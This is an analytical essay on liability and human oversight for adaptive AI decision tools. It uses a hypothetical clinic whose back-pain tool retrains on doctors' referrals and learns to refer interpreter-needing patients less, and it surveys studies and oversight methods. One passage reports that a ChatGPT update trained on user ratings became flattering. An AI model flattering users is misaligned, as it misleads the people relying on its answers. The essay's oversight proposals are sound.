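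When a tool learns from doctors, liability rules can also affect its training data. Barot notes that if responsibility for a decision lies with the algorithm, departing from its advice may seem risky to users. Suppose a doctor disagrees with the tool in 10 of every 100 cases but departs from its advice in only 4, because the law protects only doctors who follow it. The other 6 decisions go into next month's training data as her judgement, although she was following the tool's advice. Legal protection would do less damage if it covered reasonable, documented departures as fully as agreement.

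### A duty to explain without the evidence

In *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (November 2026), Ana Jankov and Piernot argued that EU law is getting better at identifying which organisation must explain a decision, but that this organisation often lacks the evidence to do so. An AI-assisted decision usually comes from a chain of models, data sources, business rules and human actions controlled by different companies. Organisations often record an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, settings, thresholds or retrieved documents that shaped the result. Without those records, the organisation may never learn what led to a disputed decision.

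In the American Workday case, employers hold the applicants' data, while legal privilege covers the vendor's bias tests. European disclosure rules may help claimants obtain evidence, but only if it still exists. The AI Act requires providers and deployers to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. Under the Product Liability Directive, an injured person generally has three years to sue after learning of the harm, the defect and who is responsible. An organisation that keeps logs only for the minimum period could lawfully delete the relevant ones long before the person sues.

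### One wrong recommendation

Suppose it is 2029, and a clinic in an EU country uses a back-pain tool that it bought the year before. The developer retrains it every month on the doctors' referrals, as its approved plan allows. In March a woman who needs an interpreter arrives with 14 weeks of pain and slight weakness in one leg. The tool scores her at 0.31 and recommends physiotherapy. Her doctor has nine minutes with her, agrees with the tool and doesn't refer her. By November the weakness is permanent, and a surgeon believes that an early operation would probably have prevented it.

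The patient will most likely start with the doctor, who examined her leg and made the decision. If any competent doctor would have referred her, the tool's advice is a poor excuse. If the signs were ambiguous, the doctor may well have acted reasonably under national law. In either case, the doctor can explain her own reasoning but not how the tool arrived at 0.31.

The clinic set the length of the appointment, and its records showed that patients who needed an interpreter got half as many referrals as similar patients. It could have found this disparity without technical knowledge of the model. The patient's right to an explanation of the score under data-protection law may depend on how heavily the clinic's doctors rely on it. She can cite *SCHUFA* if they almost always follow the tool, but if they often depart from it, the clinic can argue that a person made the decision.

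If the developer kept the March model, it can find out what the score depended on. It runs her record again without the interpreter booking, and the score rises to 0.58, enough for a recommendation to refer. The Product Liability Directive covers her kind of injury, and the developer controlled the monthly retraining. The developer can still argue that the tool was not defective, since it passed every test in the plan and reproduced the practice of qualified doctors. She will reply that patients are entitled to expect advice based on their spine, not their language. She also has to show that a referral would probably have led to an operation in time.

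The designer who chose "referred" as the label is an employee, so any claim will normally be made against the company. The other doctors, whose referrals trained the model, never met this patient, and none of them alone could have changed her score. They are unlikely to owe her anything legally. They may owe their own former patients an explanation, and they can't change their practice until somebody shows them the figures.

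If the developer has overwritten the March model, it can test only the current one. Suppose this model scores her 0.52 with the interpreter booking and 0.55 without it, because the doctors' referrals have since become more even. Those scores would wrongly suggest that she would have been referred in March and that the booking made no difference to the recommendation.

Other patients probably received the same advice for the same reason. Reaching them means running each old record through the model that scored it, with and without the interpreter booking, and then telephoning the people whose recommendation changes. This requires both the developer, which has the models, and the clinic, which has the telephone numbers.

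## Which forms of oversight can detect that a system is learning the wrong thing?

An investigator can explain bad advice months after it did harm by rerunning the patient's record through the old model. To find the fault sooner, someone has to check what the system is learning while it learns. The clinic's doctors see the tool's recommendations every day, but they may be poorly placed to check it because they also supply the decisions it learns from.

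A system learns from feedback that changes what it will recommend next. Checking the system requires a review that compares its recommendations with an independent standard, and somebody who can act on the result. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) criticise the phrase "human in the loop" for blurring learning and review, since "learning loops are not designed to provide oversight". They also think that systems that learn interactively from people are nowhere near ready for consequential uses, but this underrates how far ordinary products have gone. ChatGPT's April 2025 update was trained partly on users' thumbs-up ratings, and the trial that should have caught its flattery relied on the same kind of reaction.

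### One click with two uses

When a doctor at the back-pain clinic accepts a recommendation, that click decides the patient's treatment. It also becomes a label for next month's training and raises the agreement rate in the clinic's quality report. Developers and clinics often use the same click for training and for measuring quality because doctors don't have time to answer twice.

Suppose doctors accept 90 of 100 recommendations, but in 15 of those 90 they would have decided differently without the advice. Measured agreement is 90%, although the doctors' own judgement matches the tool only 75% of the time. Those 15 decisions also become training labels, so agreement may rise again with the next model. A falling override rate is just as ambiguous. For example, ICE's override rate fell after officials rewrote the detention tool to match officers' decisions.

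In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured how much this can make a model look better than it is. Their experiment had 410 participants and mostly used 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. Participants marked which of 20 themes each excerpt contained. Five people judged each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it. Some participants worked alone, while others saw themes suggested by the language model GPT-4.

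The researchers then graded GPT-4's output against people's answers using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model adds themes that people left out or misses themes that they chose. The same output scored 0.47 against the answers of people who had worked alone and 0.79 against the answers of people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions.

Adding more reviewers would not have exposed the problem. The five reviewers unanimously chose 8% of GPT-4's suggested themes when they worked alone, but 38% when the screen highlighted the suggestions in advance. Researchers usually take agreement between reviewers as a sign of reliability, but here it rose because the reviewers had all seen the same suggestions. They were also more confident with the suggestions, but no faster.

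The suggestions may have helped some people notice themes they would have missed, but their answers could no longer serve as an independent test of GPT-4. The participants were crowdworkers doing a task with no single right answer, and specialists might have been less influenced by the suggestions.

### What happens when people review recommendations

Specialists also follow wrong advice. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), describes a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested classification. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, whatever their level of experience.

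Expertise may change how people rate advice more than how the advice affects them. Barot describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which doctors made diagnoses with advice that supposedly came from a computer or a person, although people had written all of it. The more expert doctors rated the advice lower when they thought it came from a computer, but its quality affected their diagnoses regardless of the supposed source.

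People can also trust a system too little. In forecasting experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes tended to choose human forecasts over the algorithm's, even when the human forecasts were wrong up to twice as often.

Distrust doesn't necessarily protect people from a system's bias, as Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues found in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They asked 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. The professionals' pay depended on how well the chosen applicant had added numbers or how much money the applicant had returned to a lender.

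Some professionals received no advice. Others received advice from a "fair" program that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" one that favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told them that relying on the generic program might lead them to discriminate. The professionals followed both programs equally, but not very closely. Even when the program graded an applicant two points higher, they picked that person only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice.

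Yet the generic program changed the professionals' choices. Professionals without advice favoured women, those with the fair program favoured neither sex, and those with the generic program favoured men. A developer who trained the next version on the last group's choices would be training it on a preference for men that professionals without advice did not show. In follow-up interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness.

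Working conditions also affect review. Barot reports that people with very little time to decide follow an algorithm's suggestions closely. Staff at Polish job centres could formally override a program that sorted unemployed people into categories. But according to EDPS, they had heavy workloads and little training, and some managers discouraged or banned overrides. Where managers do this, a low override rate may reflect only their instructions.

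Wilson and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies of people working with AI. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, and the losses were concentrated in decision tasks. Adding a person tended to reduce performance where the AI was better than people and improve it where the AI wasn't. Individual review is therefore most promising where the reviewer has information that the system lacks.

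### Users' impressions of a system they teach

Developers might rely on users who correct a system every day to notice when it gets worse. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) tested how giving feedback affects users' impressions of a system. In the first of three experiments, 107 people checked a program that marked human faces in photographs and was right 80% of the time in each of three rounds. Some participants only said whether the program was right, while others also corrected its boxes.

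The researchers told some participants that their answers were for quality control and others that the program would learn from them between rounds. This made no significant difference to trust or to estimates of the program's accuracy. The program never learned anything, but those who thought they were teaching it still gave an average of 4.7 out of 7 when asked whether it used their feedback correctly.

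Participants who corrected the boxes had a more negative view of how the program had changed than those who only marked answers right or wrong. The paper's abstract says that giving feedback lowered both trust and perceived accuracy, but in this experiment the difference in perceived accuracy was borderline and the difference in trust was not significant. The stronger finding comes from the team's 2020 study, and the new analysis reuses part of that study's data.

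The other two experiments, with 144 and 94 people, used a program that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science. Some participants could edit the list of words behind each classification. Giving feedback had no significant effect on trust or perceived accuracy. Although neither program changed, people came to think over the three rounds that the text program was improving, while people in the first experiment had come to think that the face program was getting worse.

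Honeycutt and colleagues suspect that mistakes about faces are obvious and irritating, while which words are important is partly a matter of opinion. The tasks differed in other ways too, so this remains a hypothesis. But a clinic that surveyed its doctors' confidence in the tool could see that confidence rise or fall even if the model had not changed.

### Oversight by institutions

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reviewed 41 policies that rely on people to oversee algorithms and concluded that the evidence does not support these policies. Agencies usually buy an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes. Explaining the algorithm's recommendations doesn't reliably help, because explanations can make people trust wrong recommendations more.

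Green also argues that the promise of human review makes agencies too willing to adopt flawed systems and lets their leaders avoid blame. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, although he had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

Green proposes an alternative with two stages. First, an agency that wants to adopt an algorithm would have to explain in writing why the decision is suitable for an algorithm and show that the chosen algorithm is trustworthy. If the plan relies on human oversight, the agency would also need evidence that people can provide it, from experiments first with members of the public and then with the staff who would use the system. In the second stage, the public or an elected body would review the report and decide whether to approve it. Green bases the proposal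 on a rule in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology.

This puts responsibility on the people who choose the system. But experiments before adoption test only one version, and the clinic's tool will have a new version a month later. Green wants agencies to keep monitoring how staff use an algorithm, including whether overrides differ by race. An adaptive system also needs checks on each update.

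Individual review is still worth keeping, and Green does not propose to abolish it. A doctor may notice a weak leg that the record omits, and can stop a bad recommendation before it affects the patient. An evaluation that Green cites found that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their screening tool's errors. Institutions are better at detecting patterns of error across cases. A doctor who sees four patients a month who need an interpreter can't tell that the tool recommends too few referrals for them, but the clinic can check by counting a year's cases.

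### The same 200 cases before and after an update

Suppose the clinic keeps 200 old cases for testing and never trains the tool on them. In 50 of them the patient needed an interpreter, and the medical findings are similar to those in the other 150. Before releasing the May version, the developer runs all 200 cases through it and the April version and counts the recommendations that change.

| Patients | Cases | April: refer | Changed to referral | Changed to physiotherapy | May: refer |
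|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speak fluent English | 150 | 60 | 6 | 5 | 61 |
| Need an interpreter | 50 | 20 | 1 | 9 | 12 |
| All | 200 | 80 | 7 | 14 | 73 |

The overall referral rate falls only from 40% to 36.5%, but the rate for patients who need an interpreter falls from 40% to 24%. The rate for other patients barely changes. Among the patients who need an interpreter, nine of the ten changes go in the same direction. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would happen only about 2% of the time.

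The counts can't show whether the May model is worse, because the April model might have been referring too many of these patients. To check, two specialists could read the 21 changed cases without seeing either model's recommendation or any mention of an interpreter. At ten minutes a case, each would need three and a half hours. If they would refer eight of the nine patients who lost a referral, the developer should withhold the update.

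This check catches sudden changes before they reach patients. It misses any mistake that both versions make, so the 179 recommendations that stayed the same could still be wrong. It also misses problems with kinds of patients who aren't among the 200. The clinic has to pay for new test cases when practice changes, and also when a developer has kept adjusting the model until it passes, because that makes the old cases useless.

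The developer can turn the comparison into a limit on how far one update may move results. If no update could change the referral rate by more than 5 percentage points, the May model would pass with the limit applied only to all patients together, but fail with it applied to each group. Such a limit works well against accidents, such as a temporary doctor entering a batch of referrals under the wrong code. But it also blocks justified changes. If new guidelines recommend far fewer operations, a model that has correctly learned them will fail, so somebody needs the time and authority to approve exceptions.

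A limit on how much a single update can change the system also misses gradual drift across many updates, so the developer should additionally compare each version with a fixed one, much as the FDA recommends testing against the original device.

### A frozen version beside the current one

That frozen reference version can also score every new patient at the clinic alongside the current version, with the doctor seeing only the current one's advice. If both recommend referral for 40% of patients in January, and by June the current version recommends it for 30% and the frozen one for 39%, retraining has caused most of the drop. If both have fallen to 30%, the patients have probably changed.

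Comparing the current version with the frozen one reveals gradual changes in what the tool has learned, including changes too small to make it fail a test in any one month. The comparison can't reveal a bias that was already present when the developer froze the earlier version. A difference between the two also doesn't prove that the current version is wrong, because the frozen one goes out of date. In the Perth admissions study, for example, the model that failed was the one researchers never retrained.

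Running a second model takes little computing time. The larger cost is keeping it working when the hospital changes its record software and paying people to investigate when the two models give different results.

### Judgements made without the system's advice

The clinic can measure how much the tool influences doctors by hiding its recommendation in a randomly chosen 10% of cases. If doctors' decisions match the recommendation 90% of the time when they see it and 75% when they don't, the 15-point difference is the tool's immediate influence. The hidden cases also provide training labels that do not simply repeat the current model's output.

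The method misses biases that doctors already had and those they have absorbed over months of using the tool, as Glickman and Sharot's participants absorbed an AI's bias when judging faces. If the tool is useful, patients in the hidden cases also lose its benefit. The evidence builds up slowly too. A clinic with 400 back-pain patients a month would get 40 hidden cases a month, perhaps 10 of them involving an interpreter.

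A method that requires fewer resources is to have doctors record a decision before they see the recommendation. Green cites evidence that such a step can improve how people use algorithms. But recording a decision first adds work to every appointment, and doctors may think less carefully about it if they know advice is coming.

The clinic can also ask for a second opinion. EDPS distinguishes sequential reviews, where the second person sees the first decision, from parallel reviews, where neither person knows what the other decided. Only parallel review is blind, and here it should also hide the tool's advice. It catches one doctor's slips and deference to the tool. If each doctor misses 1 in 10 patients who need surgery and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 1 in 100 of these patients, but if they learned the same bad habit, both could miss the same 1 in 10. Blind review takes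 twice the staff time, so most clinics could do it only for a sample or for cases where a mistake would be serious.

Planted test cases check whether reviewers are paying attention. Airport security software inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images at unpredictable intervals and tells the operator whether they spotted each one. EDPS recommends this approach for oversight more generally. The clinic could give doctors invented patients with deliberately wrong recommendations. This would measure how well the doctors catch obvious errors, but not how often the tool makes them. The developer must also keep the invented cases out of the training data, or the tool will learn from the responses of doctors who missed the errors.

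### Audits against outcomes

All the checks so far rely on people's judgement or on another version of the model. An audit against outcomes compares what happened to patients in different groups, so it can catch a bias that the doctors, the specialists and every version of the tool share. For example, if patients who need an interpreter recover less often after the tool recommends physiotherapy than other patients with the same findings, the tool may be referring too few of them.

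The audit still can't observe how a patient would have done with the other treatment (the selective labels problem). It is also slow and needs many patients. If 30 of 50 patients who need an interpreter recover, the recovery rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 74%, so the audit could easily miss a real gap of 10 percentage points between the groups. The clinic also has to pay for follow-up calls, with interpreters, for a year or more.

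Auditing only a sample of cases reduces the cost, but the EDPS warns that people outside the sample may suffer errors that nobody notices. It recommends samples that represent different groups, with closer checks on high-risk cases and those where the system's output is less certain. For the clinic, this means including extra patients who need an interpreter, since a simple random sample would contain few of them.

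EDPS also wants outside auditors to examine how people use a system. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. Comparing these decisions with ones police made without the recommendations would show how much of the agreement was due to deference.

Auditors can also lose their independence. EDPS describes a proposal by Laux for "institutionalised distrust", which assumes that the people overseeing a system may be biased or have interests of their own. Among other measures, Laux would rotate auditors, have several people share oversight decisions, and publish the results of tests of human oversight.

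### Records and rollback

If an audit finds a problem, the developer needs records to trace its cause. These should include each model version, the data that trained it, its settings, and whether the doctor saw the recommendation before deciding. If the developer suspects that the temporary doctor's miscoded referrals caused the May model's behaviour, it can retrain the model without them and rerun the 200 test cases. If most of the nine lost referrals return, the miscoded referrals were probably the cause.

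Somebody has to examine the records to detect a problem, and the records won't include anything nobody wrote down, such as a doctor's reason for accepting advice. Keeping them also means storing and protecting patients' data for years. Keeping only the models would be cheaper, but the developer could then show that two versions differ without being able to find out why.

Rolling back to an earlier version limits the harm while the developer investigates. This requires an old version that still works with the clinic's software, staff who can switch to it quickly, and a decision in advance about who may order the switch. The old version may be out of date or have its own faults, and restoring it does not help patients who have already received bad advice.

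Going back to an earlier model also leaves the training data unchanged. If the clinic used the May model for three weeks before going back to April's, its records now include three weeks of decisions that the May model influenced. Unless the developer removes or marks those decisions, the June model will learn from them.
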